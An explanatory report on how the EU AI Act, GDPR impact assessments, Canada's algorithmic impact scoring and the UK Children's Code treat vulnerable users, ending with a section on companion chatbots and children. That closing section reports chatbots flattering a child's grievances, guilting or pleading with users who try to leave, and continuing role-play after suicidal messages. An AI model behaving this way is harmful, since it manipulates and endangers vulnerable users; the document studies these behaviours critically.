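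The European Commission notes that a smart lock, a thermostat or an appliance's child lock may count as a safety component depending on how people, particularly children and vulnerable users, can be expected to use it. It also says that harm to health includes some psychological harm, such as trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to do ordinary tasks. A reviewer may therefore have to consider who will be present when the device fails. But this matters only if the device is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment.

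Most wristbands do not meet that last condition because they are radio equipment, and manufacturers can generally assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Under the 2026 amendments, an outside assessment required only because of other risks, such as radio interference, does not count either.

The second route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
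- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and elections

A system in one of these areas is covered only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed there, and the European Commission treats the list as exhaustive.

A system is not listed just because it affects a vulnerable group, although lawmakers did consider vulnerability when they chose the entries. They listed software that decides on public benefits partly because applicants typically depend on those benefits and are in a weak position relative to the authority. But that entry covers only benefits, so it does not protect an equally dependent person who faces a system with an unlisted purpose.

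Because classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, makers have an incentive to describe that purpose carefully. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the advertising promotes them. A company that presents its AI as suitable for nearly everything, without consistently excluding the listed uses, will be treated as intending those too. Oddly, this means a general assistant can be high-risk because a benefits office might use it to assess claims, while an AI companion designed for lonely fourteen-year-olds isn't classed as high-risk.

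### Mood, fatigue and typed words

The most important listed use for wearables is emotion recognition, which means inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Under the draft guidelines, a smartwatch that uses heart rate or voice to tell its wearer that they seem sad or bored is high-risk, even if nobody else sees the result. The European Commission lists emotion recognition because it is intrusive, and because it is unreliable when people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The classification therefore doesn't depend on who wears the watch.

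The Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, so detecting them isn't emotion recognition. A car system that detects a driver falling asleep is therefore outside the entry, although it may monitor the same eyes and face as a system that detects anger. A watch could similarly change class by reporting "tired" instead of "sad", using the same sensor and perhaps much the same calculation. To prevent the most obvious evasion, the Commission says that relabelling an emotion as an "attitude" doesn't take a system outside the entry.

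The Commission says that language-based AI social companions are not specifically classed as high-risk, though one that reads emotions from voice or video calls may be. It treats the way someone types as biometric data, but not what they write. A chatbot that detects despair in a teenager's keystroke rhythm could therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in the sentence "nobody would miss me" is not. The second chatbot has much better evidence of despair and probably more influence over what happens next.

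This distinction makes sense if the worry is covert measurement of the body, but it does little to address how a system uses information about someone's feelings.

### Leaving the class again

A system on the Annex III list can still avoid being classed as high-risk under Article 6(3) if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares material for an assessment.

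The Commission's examples from benefits offices show how it separates exempt systems from high-risk ones. Software that summarises medical reports can be exempt if the caseworker also reviews the relevant information in them. A chatbot that tells the caseworker an applicant's age can be exempt too. But a chatbot that answers legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies is high-risk because its answers influence the decision, even though the caseworker remains responsible for it.

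Adding a human to the process is therefore not enough. In the home-care example, the European Commission would look at the program's task, not the nurse's. The program sets someone's hours, which is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task.

The exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. A program that uses a woman's diagnosis and history to predict how much help she needs profiles her, so it stays high-risk even if it plays only a small part in the decision. Simply sorting applicants by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because profiling involves some prediction or judgement about a person.

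However, profiling does not make an unlisted system high-risk. It only removes an exemption available to listed systems. The fitness app profiles its users, but it is not high-risk because encouraging exercise isn't a listed use.

Makers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies for the exemption. Meeting one of the four conditions is enough, even if some risk remains. Makers must document their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can overrule them, and can penalise those who misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendments removed some information from the public entry, including the summary of the grounds for the exemption. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a disability organisation that wants to know why a benefits tool is exempt will learn less from the database than it would have under the original Act.

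### Five products

The results below assume that each product does only what its description suggests and that the final guidelines follow the draft.

| Product | Banned? | Regulated-product route? | Listed use? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch that infers mood from heart rate or voice | Only at work or in education, without a medical or safety reason | Unlikely | Yes, emotion recognition | High-risk |
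| Text companion for teenagers | Only if it manipulates them or exploits their age, with significant harm likely | No, if it is just an app | No | Not high-risk, but must disclose that it is AI |
| Step-count coach | Not in ordinary use | Unlikely, unless it is a medical device | No | Not high-risk |
| Software that decides benefit eligibility | Not normally | No | Yes, if used by or for a public authority | High-risk, if it is AI |
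| Toy that urges a child to take risks | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Possibly | No | Banned |

The Act covers the benefits software only if it is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission points out that not every automated decision-making system does this. In a footnote about a different kind of software, it gives static questionnaires with fixed scoring as an example of tools without inferential features. Many programs that allocate care fit that description. If the nurse's answers go through a formula that officials wrote by hand, the program may fall outside the Act entirely, even though losing ten hours of help harms the woman just as much and the Commission's own examples of high-risk uses include prioritising home-care services.

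Whether the ban covers the toy depends largely on why it makes risky suggestions. If the maker designed a game of escalating dares, the case is close to the Commission's example. If the toy runs on a language model that occasionally suggests climbing on the furniture, a regulator would have to argue that this exploits the child's age and isn't just a malfunction. The regulated-product route might fit better, because a failure that leads a child to climb a bookcase endangers health, but that route would depend on whether toy law requires an outside assessment for that toy.

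The text companion shows the gap most clearly. The Act bans it if it manipulates teenagers into serious self-harm. If it does somewhat less harm, perhaps by discouraging them from logging off or seeing friends, its maker's main duty under the Act is to make clear that they are talking to a machine. No intermediate class requires the maker to test it on teenagers before release. The step-count coach is in nearly the same legal position, although it has far less information about its users and its messages to them are much more limited.

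### Where vulnerability does count

The Act requires the maker of a high-risk system, and some of its users, to consider vulnerable people. Under Article 9(9), the maker must consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on under-18s and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, as part of a wider process of identifying risks, reducing them and testing the result. For example, the maker of a mood-sensing watch would have to consider the effect of telling an anxious thirteen-year-old every hour that they seem sad. The requirement would not apply to the maker of a text companion intended for teenagers, because the companion is not classed as high-risk.

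Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies mainly to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, along with users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The assessment must cover how and how often they will use the system, the categories of people it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, who will oversee the system, and how people can complain. The duty would apply to a benefits office but not to someone who buys a watch for personal use.

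Article 27 comes closest of these provisions to Luna's idea of vulnerability as layers, because it requires an assessment of who is likely to be affected in the specific context. An office doing this assessment could notice that some of its applicants can't read the decision letter or have no one to help them appeal. It could also write only "elderly and disabled persons" and look no further. The 2026 amendments let organisations reuse relevant parts of a data protection assessment and require the EU's AI Office to provide a questionnaire template. Both changes should save work, but a template also makes it easier to repeat the same answers in every assessment.

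For systems that aren't high-risk, Article 95 provides for codes that companies can choose to follow. Constantinides and colleagues cited the draft version of this provision for the child's wristband. One suggested topic for the codes is assessing and preventing harm to vulnerable people, including through accessibility for people with disabilities. This is the Act's most general statement about AI and vulnerable people.

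### How a use could join the list

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation. Article 7(2) gives it eleven criteria to consider, and several closely match the reasons for flagging given earlier. These include reports of past harm, how far people depend on the outcome and can't realistically opt out, how easily a mistake can be reversed, and whether those affected are in a vulnerable position because of their age, knowledge, or economic or social circumstances. The criteria also cover benefits and any protection that other laws already provide.

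A companion chatbot for teenagers would meet some of these criteria. Its users are young, its maker knows much more about the system than they do, and such products have led to lawsuits and official inquiries. It less clearly meets the criterion about opting out, because nobody is legally obliged to use a companion chatbot, though a teenager who relies on one may find it hard to stop.

This might not matter, because a new use must first meet two conditions in Article 7(1). It must be at least as risky as those already listed, and it must fall within one of the eight existing areas, none of which covers friendship or emotional support. The Commission could probably add another use of AI in schools or benefits offices, but a text companion for use at home would need a new area, which only Parliament and the Council can create. The Commission notes in the draft guidelines that it must review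 the list every year, but the review doesn't allow it to add an area itself.

### Dates

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the two new ones since 2 December 2026. The duties for high-risk systems have not started. The European Parliament and Council postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

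One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies that follow official standards are presumed to comply with the law, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

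The guidelines were late too. The Commission was required to publish them by 2 February 2026 (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). It extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. The draft predates the July amendments, so the Commission will at least have to update the draft's discussion of safety components.

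Products already on sale get further relief. If a mood-sensing watch reaches the market before 2 December 2027, the maker can keep making and selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits program already in use could therefore keep making decisions for more than three and a half years from now before the duties apply to it.

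Because of these dates, investigators can't yet observe whether the Act's high-risk duties prevent harm, but they can ask whether the Act would have flagged a product that caused it.

### For and against a fixed list

A fixed list lets a company find out fairly cheaply, and before it has spent much on development, whether it faces the high-risk duties. Two companies with the same product should also get the same answer in different EU countries. The European Commission defends the list as a way to target the rules and spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden. If the test were whether a product affects vulnerable people, nearly every consumer product would qualify, because children, older people and people with disabilities use nearly everything. Such a test would miss few harmful products, but it would flag so many harmless ones that regulators could not examine the flagged products carefully.

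*An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), a statement that the European Disability Forum helped to draft and more than a hundred civil society groups supported, argues that lawmakers can't fully determine a system's risk in advance because it depends on the context in which people use the system. The statement criticises the rule that new high-risk uses must fit the existing areas. It also calls for the ban on exploitation to cover more than age and disability. Lawmakers partly met that last demand by adding social and economic situations, but they kept the rule about areas.

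Children's advocates object to the Act's reliance on intended purpose. The 5Rights Foundation, a British charity, has long argued that protections should apply to any digital service children are likely to use, whether or not the company designed it for them. This would cover AI companions that are officially for adults only but are often used by fifteen-year-olds. It would also create uncertainty for makers of general products, who would have to estimate how many children use them and might start checking every user's age.

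Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2023), in *Taking AI Risks Seriously*, criticised the list for relying on broad fields of application, which they argued are a poor guide to how much risk a system poses. They proposed assessing specific scenarios with a model borrowed from climate science, in which risk depends on the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and the response. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that lawmakers had fixed the categories in advance with little empirical evidence and without properly weighing risks against benefits. This criticism implies that some listed uses may not belong there and that some dangerous ones are missing.

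*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) also objects that the bans may miss manipulation that does its damage gradually, without any single event serious enough to cross the legal threshold. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly address this by counting cumulative effects when judging whether harm is significant. A regulator would still need evidence of months of small effects on people who may not have noticed them.

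Scenario-based assessment would probably track risk better than a list, but under the Act the maker would usually carry it out, and a company with a profitable companion chatbot has an incentive to imagine mild scenarios. The list is cruder but harder for companies to dispute. Lawmakers could also keep the list and cover the missing uses by adding an area for AI companions and other systems that try to change children's behaviour, with uses defined as narrowly as those for emotion recognition. Companies would still know whether the rules applied to them, and makers of text companions for teenagers would have to assess the risks before release.

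## Checklists and scores: data protection assessments and Canada's questionnaire

A fixed list misses anything left off it. The main alternative is to check a project for general warning signs, such as sensitive data or a decision that is hard to reverse, and to treat it as riskier the more signs it shows. European data protection law works roughly this way. Canada's federal government goes further and converts questionnaire answers into a score.

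### Nine criteria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations use personal data. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses data in a way likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. It must describe what it plans to do, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to the people concerned and decide how to reduce them. If a high risk would remain, it must consult the regulator before it starts.

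"Likely to result in a high risk" is vague, so in 2017 Europe's national regulators agreed on nine criteria, set out in the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, usually called WP248. As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two criteria needs an assessment, though one can be enough. The regulators gave an individual doctor's patient files as an example that needs no assessment, even though the files meet two criteria by holding health data about vulnerable people. An organisation that meets two criteria and skips the assessment must record why.

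One of the nine criteria is data about vulnerable people. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has since replaced the Working Party. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) bases this criterion on an imbalance of power, which may leave vulnerable people unable to easily consent to the use of their data, object to it or exercise their other rights. The 2017 guidelines list children, patients, older people, asylum seekers, employees and anyone else in a clearly unequal relationship with the organisation. A well-paid engineer therefore counts as vulnerable when an employer logs their keystrokes, but not when an online bookshop handles their data.

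This comes closer to covering situational vulnerability than the AI Act does, but it mainly concerns control over data. An adult in the week after a bereavement would probably not count as vulnerable, because they have the same rights against a fitness app as they had before.

### A sleep tracker for teenagers

Suppose a company sells a wristband to 200,000 people aged 13 to 17. The wristband records heart rate and movement overnight, and in the morning an app shows a sleep score out of 100. A chatbot suggests a bedtime, and the app counts how many nights in a row the user has kept to it.

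| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | The app rates each user's sleep |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | No | This would change if a school or insurer acted on the score |
| Systematic monitoring | Yes | The wristband records every night |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Heart rate and sleep patterns reveal health |
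| Large scale | Yes | The GDPR sets no figure, but 200,000 users is a lot |
| Matching or combining datasets | No | This would change if the company bought data on screen time |
| Vulnerable people | Yes | The users are children |
| Innovative technology | Arguable | Wristbands are common, but chatbots that coach teenagers on sleep are newer |
| Blocking a right, service or contract | No | Nobody loses access to anything because of a low score |

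The tracker clearly meets five criteria, so the company must do an assessment. The same tracker for adults would still meet four, so the vulnerability criterion doesn't change the result. It would do so only for a product that met exactly one other criterion, such as a small reading app that scores schoolchildren but collects little else about them. Most wearables collect health data from many people every day, which is enough to require an assessment whoever wears them.

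None of the nine criteria concerns attempts to change behaviour, so the bedtime streak adds nothing to the count. Some teenagers may worry about their score and sleep worse. A careful assessor would record this risk, because the assessment covers risks to people as well as to their data. But someone who works from the nine criteria could easily write at length about encryption and storage periods without mentioning the streak.

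National regulators also publish lists of data uses that always need an assessment. *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act* compares the lists of 30 countries with the AI Act's Annex III to find overlaps and gaps. In November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing the national lists with common EU ones, along with a common template and method. Under that proposal, a company would no longer have to check each country's list for its tracker.

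### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people rights against the decision itself, whereas Article 35 leads to a document. Under Article 22, an organisation may make fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can then generally ask for a human to step in, give their view and contest the outcome. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive data need a stronger justification, either explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law.

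The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, because an organisation can have an employee sign whatever the software produces. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank had refused credit to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in outline and argued that the bank had made the decision.

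The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in OQ's legal protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have had no duty to. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, notes that the ruling also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

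If the woman with multiple sclerosis lived in the EU, Article 22 would probably still cover the care program despite her nurse's signature. The nurse can't change the number, so the agency draws on it about as strongly as possible. Article 22 covers any automated processing, so it can also apply to hand-written formulas that fall outside the AI Act. The agency could still use the program if a law authorised it with suitable safeguards, but the woman could then demand a human review.

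The judges did not define "strongly". A nurse who changes one result in fifty might be exercising judgment, or might be accepting the other results to avoid paperwork. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published guidance on this problem in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), where it treats human oversight as one control among several.

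In February 2025 the Court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit-scoring company. People can demand an understandable explanation of how a company used their data to reach the result, and a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

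Legislators, by contrast, have been relaxing the rules on automated decisions. The Digital Omnibus would let a company rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if a human could have made the same decision. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already loosened the country's version of Article 22, so the strict limits now apply mainly to decisions that use health or other sensitive data. An organisation can usually automate other significant decisions if it tells people and lets them object and reach a human.

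Under UK data protection law, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, drafted new guidance on that definition and published an estimate of the guidance's costs and benefits (ICO, 2026). Solely automated decisions about disability benefits would normally stay under the strict limits for sensitive data because they depend on medical evidence. Decisions about people who are vulnerable through debt or bereavement may fall outside those limits if the software uses no sensitive data.

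### How Canada turns answers into a level

Canadian federal departments must fill in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support decisions about the public. The requirement does not apply to provinces or private companies, so it covers benefits and visas but not consumer wearables. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current form, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps taken to reduce it.

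Each risk answer adds points to a raw score, up to 169. The mitigation answers make up a separate score, up to 77. A department may deduct 15% from the raw score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level: up to 25% is Level I, 26–50% Level II, 51–75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

Several questions on the form concern vulnerability. In an earlier version, departments had to state whether their clients were "particularly vulnerable". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) replaced this with a question on whether the service has clients from "equity denied groups", a Canadian term for groups that face barriers to equal treatment. The new question is harder to answer dishonestly, since any large benefits programme obviously has disabled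 clients. But departments must therefore answer yes for nearly every such programme, so the answer does little to distinguish risky systems from safe ones.

Departments must also say whether the system would create barriers for people with disabilities. Other questions cover whether the effects of a decision are reversible, how long they last, and how badly a wrongful exclusion would hurt someone. Departments classify the system's role as either full automation, where the software makes the decision, or partial automation, where it supports an officer with recommendations or other outputs.

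The level then determines the department's duties. These were the main differences in the 2024 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*:

| Level | Expert review | Who may make the final decision | Explanation for a refused applicant | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | The system | General explanation published | None |
| II | At least one expert | The system | On request | None |
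| III | At least one expert | A human | With the refusal | Head of the department |
| IV | At least two experts | A human | With the refusal | Treasury Board |

The boundary between Levels II and III matters most for a vulnerable applicant, because at Level II or below, software can refuse a benefit without any human involvement.

### Scoring a disability benefit

A hypothetical system reads medical forms and recommends whether to grant a disability benefit. It learned from past decisions, connects to several government databases, and often makes mistakes that take a year to correct. The official guide gives the maximum score for each area of the questionnaire but not the points for each answer, so the scores below are illustrative. They include three assumed points for reporting that the benefit serves equity-denied groups.

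| Area | Illustrative score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project, including client groups | 12 | 22 |
| System | 7 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 30 | 55 |
| Raw score | 93 | 169 |

The raw score is 55% of the maximum, which means Level III. If the team says it serves no equity-denied group, the score falls by three points to 90, or 53%, and the level stays the same. A three-point answer changes the level only when the other answers leave the total just below a boundary. With 84 points from the other answers, for instance, it would raise the score from 50% to 51% and move the system from Level II to Level III.

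The mitigation score can matter far more. With 61 mitigation points, or 79% of those available, the team deducts nothing. One more point takes it over the 80% line, and the raw score drops from 93 to about 79, which is 47% of the maximum, or Level II. The 14-point deduction is nearly five times what the team gained by denying that its clients were vulnerable, and at Level II the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision.

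Some mitigation deserves this credit, because an appeal process or a test for bias can make a system safer. But consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 points, so a team that consults nobody can still score up to 87%. Disabled applicants might have told such a team that many of them can't complete the medical form, and that the software treats an incomplete form as weak evidence.

Applicants' vulnerability can also affect the score through the answers about consequences. The same mistake harms some people more than others, so the answers on reversibility, duration, health, finances and wrongful exclusion all depend on who the applicants are. If each step on a four-step scale is worth one point, a team that chooses the next milder option for all five lowers its score by five points. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever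 they don't know the answer, so the team that knows least about its applicants may get the lowest score.

### What departments write on the form

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, completed on an earlier version of the form, shows how these judgments work in practice. The department described a backlog of unemployment benefit recalculations. About 300,000 arise each year, and the number passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. The department's model predicts whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the department can close the "no change" cases and give officers the rest.

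The department answered that its clients were not particularly vulnerable, that the stakes were not very high, and that the effects on rights, dignity, health and finances would all be slight. The raw score was 30, which put the system at Level I. The questions on vulnerability, stakes and disability added no points, while answers about data added 18, including four because the system draws on several sources and four because it connects to other IT systems.

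The low score has some support, since the model works on ended or dormant claims, officers check a random sample of the cases it would close, and anyone who asks about their file gets a full recalculation. But people who have lost their jobs are fairly clearly in a situation that makes them vulnerable. The department acknowledged that, at worst, the model would mark a claim "no change" when the person was owed more. That person would have little reason to ask for a recalculation, because nobody would have told them that anything was wrong.

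The department reported that the model identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that one in ten closed cases should have changed, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 wrong amounts in place, some too high and some too low. On the form, the department justified its answers on reversibility, rights and dignity with the same two sentences about reducing the backlog, which don't address any of the three.

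Other departments have systems rated at higher levels. *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from the immigration department (IRCC), gives a raw score of 52 and Level II to a system that sorts work-permit applications and can find applicants eligible. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also holds assessments from Veterans Affairs Canada for a system that supports disability-benefit decisions and for a mental health benefit.

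A low score can serve as public reassurance. The Government of Canada's *How automation technology and facial recognition is used to process Canadian passports* reports that an assessment found "little to no impact on Canadians", which is the official definition of Level I. The conclusion is plausible for this tool because officers still decide first-time and children's applications and make every refusal. But a reader who doesn't know how the form works might think the conclusion came from an independent study.

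There is little evidence on the tool as a whole. An official conceded that the quality of assessments varies, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The team in charge calls the tool a work in progress. In 2024 the Canadian researcher Joanna Redden published a register of about 300 automated tools in the country's government, when fewer than 30 assessments were public. Many of those tools may not need an assessment, because they are older than the rule or make no decisions about individuals. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that some departments skip the assessment or interpret its scope narrowly.

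### Nudges and connected toys

British rules for children's services deal more directly with behaviour-change systems. The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), usually called the Children's Code, sets out 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. Departing from the code is not in itself illegal, but the regulator and the courts must take the code into account. The code requires a data protection impact assessment, so in Britain the maker of the teenage sleep tracker would need one and would not have to count criteria first.

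The final standard on nudging bans only nudges that lead children to give up unnecessary personal data or weaken their privacy settings. The ICO's *Age appropriate design code for public consultation* would also have banned nudges that lead children to extend their use of a service, but the regulator left that out of the final standard. The fitness app's "don't lose your 60-day streak" message, sent to a thirteen-year-old, would probably have broken the draft standard but doesn't break the final one.

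The regulator moved part of that concern to a different standard, on detrimental uses of data, where the ICO advises companies to present the choice to continue neutrally, without suggesting that children will lose out if they stop. A streak message does suggest this. However, the advice is about features that use personal data to keep children engaged, and a company could argue that this message gets a child moving instead. The code also permits nudges that support health and well-being. Whether it permits the bedtime streak would depend on whether the streak gets teenagers to sleep or gets them to open the app at eleven at night to protect their record.

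The ICO's *Connected toys and devices* standard covers physical products that work through an internet connection, such as a talking teddy bear that records a child's speech to personalise its replies, or a fitness band that sends activity data to the maker's servers. Makers should explain the data use before purchase and during set-up, plan for several users of different ages, and avoid collecting data without the child noticing. A light that shows when the microphone is on helps with the bear, but a light is little use on a sleep tracker because the child is asleep while it collects data.

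The code would have suited the Norwegian watches better than the "high-risk" label did. It has standards on location tracking and parental controls, under which a child should see an obvious sign when someone is monitoring them. The general law behind the code also requires adequate security, which the testers found the watches lacked.

Several large companies changed their products shortly before the code took full effect in September 2021. TikTok stopped sending notifications to 13- to 15-year-olds after 9 p.m. and to 16- and 17-year-olds after 10 p.m. YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of the regulator, later counted 128 changes to protect children at Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap between 2017 and 2024, with 42 in 2021, more than in any other year.

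The timing suggests the code mattered, but American lawmakers and campaigners were pressing the same companies that year, and most of the changes applied in many countries at once. The count also covers only what companies announced, so it doesn't show whether children slept more or spent less time on the apps.

GamesIndustry.biz's *The Children's Code* advised studios after the code's first year to assess each game and to reopen the assessment whenever they change a feature. This would help with the streak message, which may not exist at launch. Parliament has since put part of the code's approach into the 2025 Act. According to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, the Act requires companies to consider "children's higher protection matters", which include children's lower awareness of risk and their different needs at different ages.

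### Assessors who grade themselves

In all these frameworks, the organisation that wants to use the system usually answers the questions about it. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), which compares impact assessments in fields from the environment to human rights, warns against defaulting to self-assessment and narrow technical measures. Such an assessment may record what the organisation finds easy to measure and give the people who are harmed no way to dispute it. Canada's form also gives departments an incentive to score their own systems lower, because a lower score means less work for them.

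Defenders of self-assessment can fairly reply that nobody else knows the system as well as the team building it, particularly before launch. An outside assessor would need months to learn what the team already knows, and there are far too few assessors to examine every app that collects heart rates. Self-assessment also makes engineers write down answers to questions they might never have considered. If the results are public, outsiders can check them, and anyone can see that the unemployment-benefits team gave the same reason three times. The GDPR doesn't require companies to publish their assessments, so this last point applies to Canadian departments but not to the maker of the sleep tracker.

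Canada also has peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers can come from universities, civil society, outside companies or other parts of government. The Secretariat's checklist for reviewers, *Liste de vérification de l’examen*, includes whether the evidence supports the answers and whether any discrepancy points to a different impact level. This is the right check, but it applies only from Level II up, so a department that wrongly scores itself at Level I avoids the review most likely to reveal the mistake.

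A regulator can step in later, as Britain's did with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. In 2023 Snap released a chatbot called My AI to its British users, including teenagers, after assessing the risks itself. That October the regulator provisionally found that the assessment had not dealt adequately with the risks to 13- to 17-year-olds, and threatened to stop the company from using their data for the chatbot. Under this pressure Snap produced a more thorough assessment, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024, when teenagers had been using the chatbot for about a year.

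The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Rules on Impact Assessment of ADMSs Used by Public Administration* would move more of the checking to before launch. The proposal lists systems that always need an assessment and systems that are exempt, and sets out a screening procedure for the rest. It also provides for expert audits and publication. An agency could no longer avoid assessing a system on the first list by giving mild answers, but it would still do its own screening of systems on neither list.

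## Companion chatbots and talking toys used by children

Snap added its chatbot, My AI, to an app teenagers already used to message each other. Character.AI and Replika are built entirely around talking to chatbots. Character.AI offers millions of characters, many created by other users, while Replika gives each user one companion that can act as a friend, partner, mentor or therapist. Toymakers have put similar technology into stuffed animals for children who can't yet read.

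Parents have alleged in court that companion chatbots contributed to the deaths of their children. No court has decided whether that is true.

### How a conversation can go wrong

A thirteen-year-old who has fallen out with her friends might open a companion app and choose a character with a name, a face and an invented life. Developers choose these humanlike features, which affect how people behave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which people disclosed more to humanlike software, trusted it more and complied with it more.

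When a child writes that her friends are all against her, a companion chatbot may agree. This tendency to agree and flatter, known as sycophancy, comes partly from training, because developers adjust models towards replies that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right. Sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it, but a company that measures it and does nothing is choosing to let it continue.

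Over the next few weeks, the chatbot brings up things she told it earlier. Memory is a design choice too, and often a helpful one, because without it she would have to explain her situation again every evening. It also makes the companion harder to replace and gives the company a record of things she may have told nobody else.

When a child tries to log off, the chatbot may plead with her to stay, or the app may offer points for coming back tomorrow. Companion apps earn money mostly from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, so longer use brings in more money. A company can design such rewards deliberately or, as with the fitness app's streak message, let an algorithm keep whatever brings people back.

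Suppose a child writes to a companion chatbot one night that she doesn't want to be alive. The chatbot should stop playing its character and direct her to people who can help. If it carries on with the role-play, that counts as a failure because nobody intended it. But several decisions make the failure more or less likely, including whether the company built a way to detect such messages, tested that detection in long conversations and checked users' ages.

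The earlier steps make the failure more dangerous because, by that night, she trusts the chatbot, it has confirmed her worst view of her friends, and she may have stopped confiding in anyone else. Researchers have tested some of these steps separately, mostly on adults.

### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied how people leave conversations with chatbots, and first checked whether they say goodbye. Users did so in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. The share rose above half in the longest conversations, so engaged users often give an app a clear signal that they are about to leave.

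The researchers then audited six companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and say it was leaving. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative by the researchers' definition. Some replies, for example, made the user feel guilty or hinted at a selfie the user had not yet seen. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai.

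The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose. The difference between Flourish and PolyBuzz suggests that companies have a good deal of control over this behaviour.

The researchers tested the replies by having 1,161 American adults chat with a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

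| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent | Effect size for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | Comparison group |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 1.02 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 0.52 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 0.60 |
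| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 0.38 |

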